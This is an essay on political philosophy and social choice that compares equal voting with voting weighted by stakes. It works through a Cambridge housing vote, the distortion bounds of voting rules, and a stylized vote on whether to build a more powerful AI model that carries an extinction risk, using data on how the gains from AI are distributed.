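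### Do weighted votes create inferiors?

Niko Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023) starts from people's objection to being beneath someone else. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, explains how Kolodny applies this to government. Officials' power over citizens looks like the kind of hierarchy he objects to, but it becomes acceptable if the citizens as a body control the officials and each citizen has an equal opportunity to influence what the officials do. Kolodny's *Replies* to critics also describes equal influence as a natural remedy where shared social arrangements make some people inferior to others.

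On this view, a person with six votes stands above a person with one, even if the six votes produce better decisions. Kolodny allows some unequal power if it serves impersonal reasons, such as protecting rights, and comes with no more discretion than the job needs. Extra votes to protect Ada's income don't seem to serve an impersonal reason. Bistagnino points out that the unequal power Kolodny allows may be legitimate but would not be democratic without equal influence.

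*Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* responds directly to Kolodny and to Elizabeth Anderson, who raises the same objection. It argues that people with different voting weights can still relate as moral and social equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. Whether this is plausible seems to depend on who has the extra votes, and how often. Nobody is in charge of the workshop if Ada dominates the decision about the saw, Ben the one about the kiln and Cora the one about the window, but if Ada dominates all three, Ben and Cora can fairly complain that she runs it.

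Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, think people can object to unequal votes without believing in equal influence. In their view, everyone should have *enough* of a say. This usually means equal votes, because the value of a vote depends on how many votes other people have. If two people are dividing a cake and one has 51% of the votes, the other's 49% is worth no more than 1% would be. People who have one vote where others have two may also conclude that society regards them as lesser citizens, which damages their standing and self-respect.

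The cake example works because there are only two voters. Bengtson and Nielsen consider a country of five million voters in which one random person has two votes. They accept that everyone else may still have enough of a say, but argue that if so, the extra vote is also too small to matter for equality. They prefer their own view partly because a country where nobody can vote satisfies equality perfectly.

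They also suggest that a lone member of a permanent minority who gets a second vote, and still loses every time, may not have enough of a say. They don't propose giving out more votes, but their reasoning makes it harder to treat one vote each as the fixed answer.

### Equal chances or equal effects

Most defenders of equal influence mean an equal *opportunity* to influence decisions. Brighouse took this side in 1996, well before the article with Fleurbaey, asking why it should matter if an enthusiast for politics has more influence than someone who "prefers to hone his psychic talents". Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, disagrees. Australia gave its First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections in 1962 but, until 1983, exempted them from the legal duty to vote that applied to everyone else. Overall turnout was about 95%, but by many accounts First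 Nations turnout was much lower. Wodak argues that the exemption gave them no less opportunity than other citizens but made them less equal politically, because they had less actual influence. In Wodak's view, the state should treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law, which is a reason to make voting compulsory for all of them.

This conflicts with stakes-proportional influence when it comes to turnout. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't mind low turnout when the people staying home have little at stake, but Wodak would consider it a loss of equality, at least if the state could have prevented it.

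Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, suggests a way to take stakes into account while giving everyone an equal vote. Before voting, citizens would consider everyone's claims and weigh each in proportion to how much the decision affects the person making it. Ben and Cora would see that the saw is worth $600 to Ada and costs the two of them $200 in total, and all three would vote for it. But the method depends on Ben and Cora being fair-minded. If they vote for their own peace and quiet, Ada loses, as she would under ordinary equal votes.

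### An equal risk and nothing else

Suppose everyone alive could vote on an experiment that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone and no other effect. Suppose also that everyone would lose the same amount by dying. Nobody has a reason to vote yes, so the experiment would be rejected, but the rules still differ on how much each ballot should count.

Under independent proportionality, if each of n people has a stake of s, each person's share of the votes is s/(ns) = 1/n. The size of the risk cancels out, so votes would be equal whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. They are equal only because the experiment affects everyone equally, and would become unequal if it also made some people rich.

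A theory of justice may not give the same answer. Under the square-root curve, a person who would fall from 25 to 16 gets a weight of 1 and a person who would fall from 9 to 0 gets 3, though both would lose 9. Multiplying both weights by one in a thousand leaves the ratio at three to one. Equal losses therefore produce equal votes only if people start out equally well off, or if the theory counts everyone's losses the same.

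Equal influence gives everyone one vote regardless of their stakes, and would do the same if the experiment made some people rich. Kolodny's reason would be that whoever can run the experiment has power over everyone's life. Christiano's argument is less certain to apply worldwide, because people in different countries don't share a common world, even though they have equal stakes in this vote. The difficulty for Bengtson and Nielsen is that, with billions of voters, each vote has so little effect that perhaps nobody has enough of a say. They accept that there may be a reasonable limit to the size of an electorate, but it is hard to justify excluding anyone from a vote on whether to risk killing them.

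The equal quantum may give people unequal votes on a risk they face equally. Suppose a farmer and a banker each have 10 at stake in the experiment, while the farmer has another 10 at stake in all other decisions combined and the banker has another 90. If both divide their one vote according to their stakes, the farmer puts half of it toward the experiment and the banker puts a tenth. The farmer then has five times as much say over the experiment as the banker.

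The gap nearly disappears when the danger is great enough. If the experiment were certain to kill everyone, each would have 10,000 at stake in it, and the farmer would use 0.999 of their votes on it and the banker 0.991. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, though, the banker could match the farmer only by giving up almost half of their own say over everything else.

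## Measuring stakes: a housing vote

Every example so far stipulated what each person had at stake, but in a real vote somebody would have to estimate it. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) studies how much such estimates could improve the results of voting. It starts from a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city had proposed allowing taller buildings, which would add affordable housing but change the skyline and perhaps put existing homes in shadow. Burhan Azeem, the councilor who proposed the change, granted that people are sensitive about tall buildings but asked whether a building's height should matter more than people without stable housing.

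Suppose 100 residents voted on the proposal. Ten are renters at risk of losing their homes, and each would gain 100 if it passed. The other 90 own homes and worry about property values, and each would lose 1.

With one vote each, the proposal fails by 90 to 10. Rejecting it is worth 90 × 1 = 90 to the residents in total, while accepting it would be worth 10 × 100 = 1,000, about eleven times as much. If votes are proportional to stakes, the renters have 1,000 of the 1,090 votes, or about 92%, and the proposal passes. Equal votes could go wrong in the same way on mask rules, wheelchair ramps or bus routes, because a few people may depend on something that most people barely notice.

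Flanigan and colleagues write that the chosen numbers don't matter much, which is true as long as a renter has more than nine times as much at stake as a homeowner. At eight times, the homeowners would win the weighted vote by 90 to 80, and rejecting the proposal would produce the larger total. So it isn't enough to show that renters have much more at stake.

The "eleven times" figure also depends on counting each person's worse outcome as zero. If everyone had another 100 units of well-being whatever happened, the totals would be 11,000 and 10,090. The difference would still be 910, but the larger total would be only 9% higher.

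### One number for each voter

With two options, a voter's stake is the difference between how good each would be for that voter. With three or more, it is less obvious what to measure. Flanigan and colleagues define a stakes function as any rule that turns these values, called utilities, into a single number, without regard to which option is the favorite. They mostly use the range (the best utility minus the worst), the maximum (the best utility), and the sum of all the utilities.

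Suppose Cambridge could allow ten stories, allow six, or change nothing. One renter would be safe with either new height and has utilities (1, 1, 0). Another would be safe only with ten stories and has utilities (1, 0, 0). A third resident is equally content with all three options.

| Utilities | Range | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

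The sum gives the first renter twice the weight of the second, which seems odd because the first would be happy with two of the three outcomes and the second with only one. One could just as well measure the gap between a voter's favorite and the average of the other options, which would give the first renter ½ and the second 1.

The resident who doesn't mind either way is a bigger problem. No option would make any difference to this person, but the maximum gives them as many votes as either renter, and the sum gives them more than anyone else. The maximum can go wrong even with two options. Suppose a landlord would be at 99 with the new buildings and 100 without them, while a renter would be at 50 with them and 0 without them. If votes are weighted by the maximum, the landlord wins by 100 to 50, despite having 1 at stake against the renter's 50. Only the range fits the ordinary idea of a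 stake, which is the difference a decision could make to someone.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes separately for every pair of options, which captures differences that the range misses. Both renters have a range of 1, but in a choice between ten stories and six, the renter who is safe with either has nothing at stake and the other has 1.

### How badly a vote can go

The distortion of a voting rule is its worst-case loss of welfare, measured as a ratio. It is the largest possible value, across all possible voter utilities, of the total welfare the best option would have produced divided by the total welfare the winner produces. In the housing vote, the best option would have produced about 11 times as much total welfare as the winner.

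Without information about stakes, there is no limit to how much worse a voting rule's choice can be than the best option. Suppose voters split evenly between options A and B, so the ballots give no good reason to prefer either. If the rule picks A, its supporters might gain only 0.001 each, when B's supporters would have gained 1 each. B would then have produced a thousand times the total benefit, and the ratio would be even larger if A's supporters gained less. This applies to every rule that picks its winner from rankings alone, without randomness.

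Flanigan and colleagues prove that even if officials know everyone's stakes exactly, any such rule can still lose by a factor of at least *m* − 1 when there are *m* options. For example, suppose 300 residents are choosing among four sites for a housing block. A hundred rank site A first, another hundred B, and the remaining hundred C. Everyone ranks site D second.

Every resident may like D as much as their favorite, or D may be useless to all of them and ranked second only because the remaining sites are useless too. The ballots would be the same in both cases. The residents would also all have equal stakes, so weighting their votes by stakes changes nothing. A rule that picks D may therefore pick a site that benefits nobody, while a rule that picks A may produce 100 units of welfare where D would have produced 300, a threefold loss. With ten options, the same kind of example gives a ninefold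 loss.

Plurality voting, where the option with the most first-place votes wins, comes close to this limit. If officials weight votes by the range or the maximum, its loss is at most a factor of *m*. The proof is short if we count each voter's worst option as zero:

1. The *m* options share all the weighted votes, so the winner has at least 1/*m* of them.
2. Everyone who voted for the winner gets their full stake from it, so the winner produces at least 1/*m* of all the stakes combined.
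3. No option could produce more than all the stakes combined, so the best one is at most *m* times as good as the winner.

Weighting by the sum is much worse than weighting by the range. With ten options, plurality can lose by a factor of 45 or more under the sum, compared with at most 10 under the range.

The housing vote is an easy case because it has only two options. There *m* − 1 is 1, meaning no loss at all, and weighting by the range achieves it, in line with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem. With three or more options, one number per voter isn't enough to guarantee the best result. (Letting chance play a part helps somewhat. One lottery rule keeps the expected loss to roughly the square root of *m*, but it's hard to imagine a city settling its building heights that way.)

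Knowing the stakes gives most other well-known rules no worst-case guarantee. These include the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking; the veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places; and every rule that always elects an option if it beats each rival head to head. In the example with four sites, D beats every rival by 200 to 100 and has the highest Borda score. If A, B and C each come last for one group, D is also the only site that nobody ranks last. All these rules would then choose D, even if it were useless to everyone.

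Flanigan and colleagues are cautious about reading this as a strong argument for plurality, which has a poor reputation because it ignores everything below a voter's first choice. They note that these are worst cases, and that in ordinary elections the winners under other rules may well be many people's favorites. They also suggest that rankings may contain too little information, in which case a better ballot might help more than a different way of counting.

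Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reach nearly the opposite verdict by assuming that voters make mistakes. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter ranks X above Z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of X − utility of Z)))

where β is higher when ballots follow interests more closely. In large electorates, the Borda count's loss then has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of options, while plurality's loss can grow with it. If β is 5 and there are 100 options, Borda loses at most a factor of about 5.1, but plurality can lose nearly 49.

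One way to understand this is that voters' mistakes partly weight the result by stakes. People with little at stake vote almost at random, so their votes mostly cancel out. If we scale the housing vote so that a renter has 1 at stake and a homeowner 0.01, and keep β at 5, about 99% of renters vote yes but only 51% of homeowners vote no. The proposal passes with about 54%, though every ballot counts the same. But this depends on homeowners being confused, and someone who would lose only a little from a tall building next door may still know exactly which way to vote.

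### Rough estimates

Nobody could say whether losing a home is 60 or 100 times as bad as a small fall in a house's value, but Flanigan and colleagues prove that the weights can be approximate. If officials overstate some voters' stakes relative to others' by a factor of up to *d*, the loss is at most *d* times what it would be with the correct stakes. This holds for any voting rule and for any stakes function that doubles when all of a voter's utilities double, as the range, maximum and sum do.

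The proof treats a mistaken weight as a correct weight for a different person. If officials overstate a voter's stake fivefold, that voter has the same weight as someone who would gain five times as much from every option. Replacing the real voters with these imaginary ones changes the total welfare of any option by at most a factor of five, so the loss can't grow by more than that factor.

If a Cambridge renter's true stake were 100 times a homeowner's and officials estimated it at 20 times, they would be off by a factor of 5, but the proposal would still rightly pass, by 200 votes to 90. If they estimated it at 8 times, they would be off by a factor of 12.5 and the proposal would fail. The renters would then miss out on about 11 times what the homeowners would save, which is just within the bound. Errors in the renters' favor can also do harm. If the true ratio were 5 and officials used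 10, the proposal would pass by 100 to 90, although the homeowners would lose 90 in total and the renters would gain only 50.

So rough estimates are good enough when one side's total stake is far larger than the other's, but not when the totals are close. But the theorem assumes there is a true stake that officials can misestimate. People who disagree about what a stake consists of may also disagree about how large an error is, or who made it.

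### Feelings, money or something else

The simplest method is to ask people how strongly they feel. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) shows that even a crude answer is useful. It models voters and candidates as points in a space, where a result is worse for a voter the farther away the winner is. With two candidates and ordinary ballots, the winner's total distance from the voters can be up to three times that of the better candidate. If each voter also reports whether the other candidate is at least 2.4 times as far away as their favorite, the worst case falls to 1.83 times.

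Exact answers would reduce it only to about 1.41, because they are relative. Someone who likes A twice as much as B may have a great deal or almost nothing at stake. Abramowitz and colleagues list other signs of strong feeling, such as donations, volunteer hours and the time people take to answer survey questions, but consider all of them imprecise. Donations and volunteering also depend on how much money and time people can spare.

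People can feel more or less strongly about a decision than their interests warrant. A homeowner may be furious about a shadow across the garden, while a renter may not know that the landlord is about to sell. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who reject extra votes for strong feelings, have particular difficulty with cases where women support decisions that keep them subordinate. People who have learned to expect little may report small stakes. Still, officials can't just ignore what people say about their own lives. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that in many theories of justice, a person's interests depend largely on what that person considers important.

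Money is easier to count, but it could reverse the Cambridge result. Suppose each homeowner would lose $20,000 in property value, while each renter forced out would lose $6,000 in moving costs and higher rent. The homeowners would have $1.8 million at stake and the renters $60,000, so the homeowners would get about 97% of the votes. Angell and Huseby deny that the sum at stake shows how strong an interest is. Asking people what they would pay for a result doesn't solve the problem, because a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. Flanigan and colleagues warn that poorer voters would buy fewer votes, which would understate their stakes.

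A health measure would probably favor the renters, since losing a home can make people ill and a slightly lower house price usually doesn't. But it would count a homeowner's savings, or a renter's ties to the neighborhood, only to the extent that they affected someone's health. Years of life seem a natural unit for measuring a risk of death, though younger people usually have more to lose.

Angell and Huseby's own measure, autonomy, also includes the choices people would have if they changed their plans. A renter who had to leave Cambridge would therefore lose something if they could no longer use its schools and jobs, even if they don't use them now. Angell and Huseby accept that an official body might struggle to collect all this information, and that collecting it might invade people's privacy.

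Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use a theory of justice to measure stakes. A theory that gave priority to the worse off would probably increase the renters' weight further.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, asks anyone who weights consent by stakes to defend the scale they use instead of letting convenient data determine who counts. In a housing vote, the convenient data would be property values, which cities already record for tax purposes. A renter's risk of eviction is much harder to look up. A city could at least publish the result on several scales, so residents could see whether the choice of scale changed the outcome.

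### Who sets the weights

In Cambridge, the renters would get 92% of the votes on one scale and 3% on another, so an official could tilt the result by choosing the scale, without falsifying any numbers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a vote because officials may not know which option people favor. In the housing example, though, everybody knows which option each group favors. An official who gives each renter ten votes instead of eight has in effect decided the outcome, unless enough people vote against their own interests.

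Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that voting systems once excluded people without property, partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. This was also a kind of proportionality, but it measured stakes in a way that suited property owners. The same measure would leave the renters in Cambridge with no vote.

Setting someone's stake at zero removes them from the constituency, so misjudging stakes can wrongly deny people a vote. In the Cambridge example, people who would move to the city if they could afford it might gain a lot from taller buildings, but they aren't among the 100 voters.

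Less ambitious uses of stakes are easier to defend. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Australian deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discussed reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people in depth. The organizers deliberately over-represented Indigenous people in some discussion groups. They needed only a rough judgment that the issue affected Indigenous people far more than others, and anyone could examine that judgment. Where officials can't make a publicly acceptable case for reweighting votes, or can't estimate stakes at all, Flanigan and colleagues suggest having voters divide a fixed amount of voting power among several elections.

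Another possibility, like Tanasoca's, is to leave the weights equal and hope that voters consider one another. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) models voters who give some weight to their own interests and the rest to everyone's average welfare. If all voters are even slightly public-spirited, several common rules no longer have unlimited distortion. In the housing vote, accepting the proposal is worth 10 to the average resident and rejecting it is worth 0.9. A homeowner who puts 10% of the weight on the average values accepting at 0.1 × 10 = 1 and rejecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and so narrowly prefers to vote yes.

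They also consider why officials who know what would be best for everyone shouldn't simply choose it. They answer that people could see this as undemocratic, because voters have the right to decide how much the common good should count. Someone could make the same complaint if officials set the weights in a vote and could predict the result. Public-spirited voting avoids this complaint, but the homeowners still need a fair idea of what the renters have at stake. Even the most public-spirited homeowner would vote no if they thought each renter would gain only 8.

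## One shared risk, unequal gains: the decision to build a stronger AI model

In the Cambridge example, renters and homeowners had different amounts at stake in the same buildings, but they didn't all face the same danger. A decision to build a stronger AI model combines a risk of extinction, which everyone would share, with gains and losses that vary enormously from person to person. Economists have begun to measure how unevenly AI's gains and lesser harms are distributed. Nobody has measured what each person would get from a model that doesn't exist yet, so we need some invented numbers to work out what a vote on building one would decide.

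### Who gains so far

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, put a money value on the working time AI already saves. They used samples of a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the occupational tasks Anthropic had matched to them. Claude estimated how long a person would need for each task with and without AI. It estimated, for example, that modifying a piece of software takes about three and a half hours without AI and 18 minutes with it, while using AI to answer a customer's questions saves only about 17 minutes. Fan and Nguyen priced the saved hours at each country's wages and scaled the result up to cover other companies' AI.

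Across 86 countries, the time saved is worth about $2.7 trillion a year, or from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about how much people use AI. High-income countries get 96% of that value. It equals 4.2% of GDP in those countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones.

The time savings are also uneven within countries. Professionals make up 23% of American workers but account for 84% of the time saved. In Tanzania, nearly all of the time saved goes to professional occupations that employ fewer than 5% of workers. This may be changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the savings became less concentrated at the top in 43 of 81 countries, compared with 23 in the previous three months.

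These figures show the pattern more reliably than the amounts. They leave out China, where Anthropic doesn't operate, and companies that build Claude into their own software. Saving an hour of work also doesn't mean that a worker earns an extra hour's pay. The employer may keep the benefit or decide it needs fewer employees, and Fan and Nguyen leave open how much of the gain workers will keep.

Owners are likely to do well either way. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which would benefit its shareholders. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) models an economy in which firms choose how much AI to adopt, and finds that these choices amplify wealth inequality. At the end of 2025, most of the leading listed AI companies were headquartered in the United States or China, according to the World Bank's *World Development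 Report 2026* (2026).

Computing capacity is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. Epoch AI's earlier count by location, from May 2025, put about three quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The United States also has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The noise and the strain on local power supplies from data centers therefore fall largely on people in the country that has the most to gain, though often not on the people who stand to gain.

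More people use AI than own any part of it, but use is also uneven. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts the share of working-age people who used AI in the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. The second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news story about Microsoft's next edition. Both shares rose, but the gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. People in Malawi and Laos use AI less than their countries' income and internet access would predict, probably because developers have little text in their languages to train on.

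### Who loses work

The risk to jobs is greater in rich countries, where more people do office work. Generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The shares of jobs that it could make more productive are much closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. (The foreword to the World Bank's full report gives higher automation figures, more than a third against less than a tenth, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.)

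Taken alone, these numbers suggest that poorer countries have nearly as much to gain as rich ones and much less to fear. But *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) found that even in poor countries, the clerks whose work AI could take over usually have an internet connection, while many of the people AI could help do not. The losses may therefore arrive before the gains. Office jobs are also a large share of the good jobs in these countries, and such jobs helped bring women into paid work in today's rich countries.

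But Gmyrek and colleagues think the usual measures exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of AI in poor countries, because workers there do less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled the world economy in *The Global Impact of AI* and found that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

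Young people may do badly even where AI skills pay well. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* that jobs asking for AI skills offer higher wages, but the spread of those skills is associated with lower employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work and does little to help workers.

Some of AI's gains in poor countries are already impressive. The World Bank's examples include AI imaging in Bangladesh that raised the number of patients screened daily for diabetic eye disease by 40%, weather forecasts that saved small farmers in one Indian state as much as $560 each, and a tutoring system in Ghana that provides nearly a year's worth of mathematics by text message for as little as $5 per student. The World Bank expects the most immediate benefits to come from off-the-shelf tools, many of them small and cheap. People would keep those benefits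 even if nobody built a stronger model, so someone with a great deal at stake in AI may have much less at stake in whether the next frontier model is built.

### A hundred voters

Suppose a hundred people vote on whether a company may build a stronger model. If it does, everyone dies with probability *p*, which costs each person *L* = 100. Otherwise they all survive, and each person gains *g*, or loses if *g* is negative. If the company doesn't build the model, everybody stays at 0. A person's net stake is the size of what remains after adding together all their expected gains and losses:

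|(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*|

Ten of the voters are investors with a *g* of 20, thirty are professionals with a *g* of 4, and sixty are bystanders with a *g* of −1, perhaps because their job prospects get a little worse or their electricity costs more. These numbers are illustrative, because the evidence suggests large gains for a few people and little for most but doesn't establish the amounts. It may well be wrong to assume that death is an equal loss for everyone.

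A *g* of 4 means that the gain is 4% as large as the loss from dying, so a professional would accept a risk of up to 4/104, or about 3.8%. An investor would accept up to 20/120, or one in six, the odds in Russian roulette. Hardly anyone would take those odds for money, though a person with a fatal disease might take them for a cure. Bystanders lose even if the model doesn't kill them, so they vote no however small the risk is.

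At a risk of 1%, each investor has a net stake of 0.99 × 20 − 1 = 18.8 in favor of building. Each professional has 2.96 in favor, and each bystander has 1.99 against. With one vote each, the bystanders win 60 to 40. If votes are proportional to net stakes, building wins about 277 to 119.

| Risk of extinction | One vote each (for–against) | Votes by net stake (for–against) | Total gains minus total losses |
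|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40–60 | 320–60 | +260 |
| 1% | 40–60 | 277–119 | +157 |
| 2% | 40–60 | 234–179 | +55 |
| 3% | 40–60 | 190–238 | −48 |
| 5% | 10–90 | 140–393 | −253 |
| 50% | 0–100 | 0–4,870 | −4,870 |

The weighted vote approves building exactly when total expected gains exceed total expected losses, in line with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem if everyone's gains count equally. Here, that means it approves building if the risk is below about 2.5%. This threshold depends only on the average gain, which is 2.6 (2.6/102.6 ≈ 2.5%). It would be the same if the ten investors took the entire gain and everyone else got nothing.

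If each person has one vote, the proposal to build loses even when the risk is zero. The bystanders would vote against a perfectly safe model just as they would against one with a 3% chance of killing them, so equal voting gets the better result at 3% largely by luck. It is therefore a weaker safeguard against extinction than the table might suggest.

The bystanders' small loss matters a lot. If the World Bank's optimism is justified and each bystander would gain 1 instead, all hundred people would vote to build at any risk below about 1%. Above that level, the bystanders would vote against building and win every equal vote by at least 60 to 40, while the weighted vote would still approve building at risks of up to about 3.7%.

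The result of an equal vote is also fairly easy to change. In the original example, with a 3% risk, the investors could promise eleven bystanders about 4.1 each if everyone survives. This would cost the investors about 45 of their combined gain of 200. Those eleven would then slightly prefer building, which would pass by 51 to 49 even though total losses exceed total gains. The promise needn't be a bribe, since a tax rebate or a new research campus in one region could have the same effect. The promise wouldn't change the result of a weighted vote, because moving gains from one person to another leaves the total the same.

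When the total is positive, sharing the gains can do more good. At a risk of 1%, the investors could pay each of the sixty bystanders slightly more than 2, about 121 in all, and still keep a large gain. Everyone would then have a reason to vote yes under either rule.

### When a person's gains cancel their risk

As the risk rises toward 3.8%, the professionals' expected gain and their expected loss from extinction become nearly equal. At exactly 3.8%, each of them has a net stake of

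0.962 × 4 − 3.8 = 0.048

An investor has 15.4 votes and a bystander has 4.8. The thirty professionals make up 30% of the electorate but together have about 0.3% of the votes, fewer than one investor. Yet they each face the same 3.8% chance of death as everyone else.

In one way this makes sense. On balance, the professionals hardly care whether the company builds the model, so a rule meant to produce the best total outcome works almost as well if it ignores them.

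Giving people power in proportion to their net stakes makes much less sense if people should have a say because a decision affects their lives. A patient deciding on a dangerous operation whose possible benefits just balance its risks has a net stake of almost zero, while the surgeon would earn a fee. If power went by net stakes, the surgeon would have more say than the patient over whether to operate. Almost everyone would find this absurd, even if the patient were indifferent. The patient seems to deserve more say because they would be the one taking the risk.

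The same thing can happen to anybody who stands to gain from the model. A person's net stake is zero when *p* equals *g*/(*g* + 100), so the investors, for example, have almost no say when the risk is near 16.7%. The bystanders never lose their say because they have no gain to set against the risk. So compensating people for a danger can take away their votes, even if it leaves them no worse off overall, which is awkward for a rule that should give people control over what happens to them.

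### When the stakes become equal

Everyone would lose their life in an extinction, which seemed to make it the clearest case for equal votes. In the model, stakes do become nearly equal when the risk is high enough. At a 50% risk, an investor has 40 at stake, a professional 48 and a bystander 50.5. But at that risk all hundred people oppose building, so they would reject it under any weights.

They are unanimous at any risk above 16.7%, well before their stakes become similar. As long as some of them disagree, the largest net stake is at least 1.6 times the smallest, and often far more. At a risk of 1%, an investor has more than nine times as much at stake as a bystander. With these numbers, the proportionality principle gives people nearly equal votes only when they already agree.

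If everyone stood to gain the same amount, their stakes would be equal at any level of risk, so their votes would carry equal weight. But they would also all vote the same way, unless they disagreed about how large the risk was.

People who face the same danger can still have unequal stakes, because at low risks the gains can matter more to some of them than the danger does. At a risk of 1%, an investor's expected gain is almost 20 times their expected loss from extinction.

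### Counting gains and losses separately

One way to give the professionals their say back is to use gross stakes, which count a person's expected gains and losses by size without setting them against each other. In the model, a person's gross stake is

(1 − *p*)|*g*| + *pL*

At a risk of 3.8%, each professional now has 3.85 + 3.8, or about 7.6. Together they have 31% of the votes, almost exactly their share of the electorate. Angell and Huseby's measure seems closer to this version than to the net one, because it depends on how many of a person's interests a decision affects and how much it helps or harms each one.

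Weighting votes by gross stakes can give the wrong result by the standard of total gains and losses. At a risk of 3%, building passes by about 430 to 238, although the expected losses of 358 exceed the expected gains of 310. This happens because each professional votes with a weight of 6.88 despite favoring building only slightly, with a net stake of 0.88. If votes were weighted by net stakes, building would fail by 238 to 190.

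With gross stakes, a small change in the risk can also reverse the result. At a risk of 3.8%, building passes by 460 to 286. At 3.9%, the professionals switch from barely in favor to barely against, and building fails by 524 to 231. This would be uncomfortable in practice, because nobody can estimate the risk of extinction to a tenth of a percentage point. With net stakes, the professionals have so few votes around this point that their switch makes almost no difference.

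A worse problem is that a gross stake depends on how finely someone divides up the effects. Suppose a professional's gain of 4 consists of better medical treatment worth 10 and a loss of 6 at work. If an official counts these separately, the professional's gross stake at a 3% risk rises from 6.88 to 18.52, though nothing in their life has changed. Someone who owned shares in an AI company and had placed an equal bet against them could claim a large gross stake with no money at risk. Any real rule would have to say which effects count as separate, and people would have a reason to argue for splitting effects more finely.

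A compromise would be to use net stakes but give nobody less than their expected loss from extinction, which is *pL*. At a risk of 3.8%, each professional would then have 3.8 votes instead of 0.048. Building would pass when it shouldn't at risks between about 2.5% and 3.4%, whereas with gross stakes the mistake continues up to 3.8%. The minimum would also be harder to manipulate, since it doesn't depend on any list of effects. (Another possibility is to ask about the risk and the gains in separate votes.)

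How much these mistakes matter depends on what the votes are for. If votes are only a way to find the best total result, net stakes are clearly better. If votes should also let people decide what risks they will run, as the autonomy argument suggests, it may be worth accepting some worse results to avoid leaving nearly a third of the electorate with almost no say.

### Rich and poor countries

The investors, professionals and bystanders don't correspond neatly to rich and poor countries. Many of the people who would lose their jobs live in rich countries, and a doctor in Dar es Salaam may gain more than a clerk in Ohio. Fan and Nguyen's figures are a better starting point for a rough estimate of how the rules would divide power between countries.

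Suppose that a stronger model would bring each person a gain worth 4.2% of their income in high-income countries, 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries, and that extinction counts as a loss of 100%. About 17 of every 100 people live in high-income countries, 75 in middle-income countries and 8 in low-income countries. This is again only an illustration. It uses the value of the time that existing AI saves as a proxy for the gains from a future model, relies on a middle-income figure that excludes China, and treats everyone in a group as alike.

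At a risk of 1%, people in high-income countries expect to gain on balance, and everyone else expects to lose.

| Where people live | One vote each | Share of votes by net stake | Share of votes by gross stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries (for) | 17% | 59% | 41% |
| Middle-income countries (against) | 75% | 33% | 55% |
| Low-income countries (against) | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Result | fails | passes | fails |

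If everyone had one vote, people in poorer countries could block the model. Under net stakes, 17% of humanity could approve it over the objections of the other 83%, because the 17% have so much more to gain. This is the right result by the standard of total gains and losses, since the expected gains still slightly exceed the expected losses. Gross stakes again give the wrong result, this time by rejecting the model. They also give someone in a high-income country nearly five times as many votes as someone in a low-income one, although both face the same chance of dying.

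When people's gains and losses almost cancel, weighting votes by net stake leaves them with little say. This effect is much larger here than among the hundred voters. At a risk of 0.6%, gains and losses almost cancel for people in middle-income countries. They are three quarters of humanity but would have about 0.4% of the votes, while high-income countries would have 93%. It would be hard to present this to people in India or Brazil as a fair way to decide whether to risk their lives.

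A prioritarian measure of stakes would give poorer countries more influence. At a 1% risk of extinction, counting gains and losses one and a half times as heavily for people outside the high-income countries would be enough to defeat the proposal to build the model, so the result of the vote could depend on how much extra weight their stakes receive.

Any of these rules would give poorer countries more say than they have now. If only people in high-income countries could vote, and each voted in their own interest, they would accept a risk of up to about 4% on these numbers, while the world as a whole starts to lose at about 1.2%. At any risk between those two figures, a democratic decision in the rich countries would impose a net loss on humanity. The group that decides now is even smaller, since the decision mostly belongs to a few companies and their investors.

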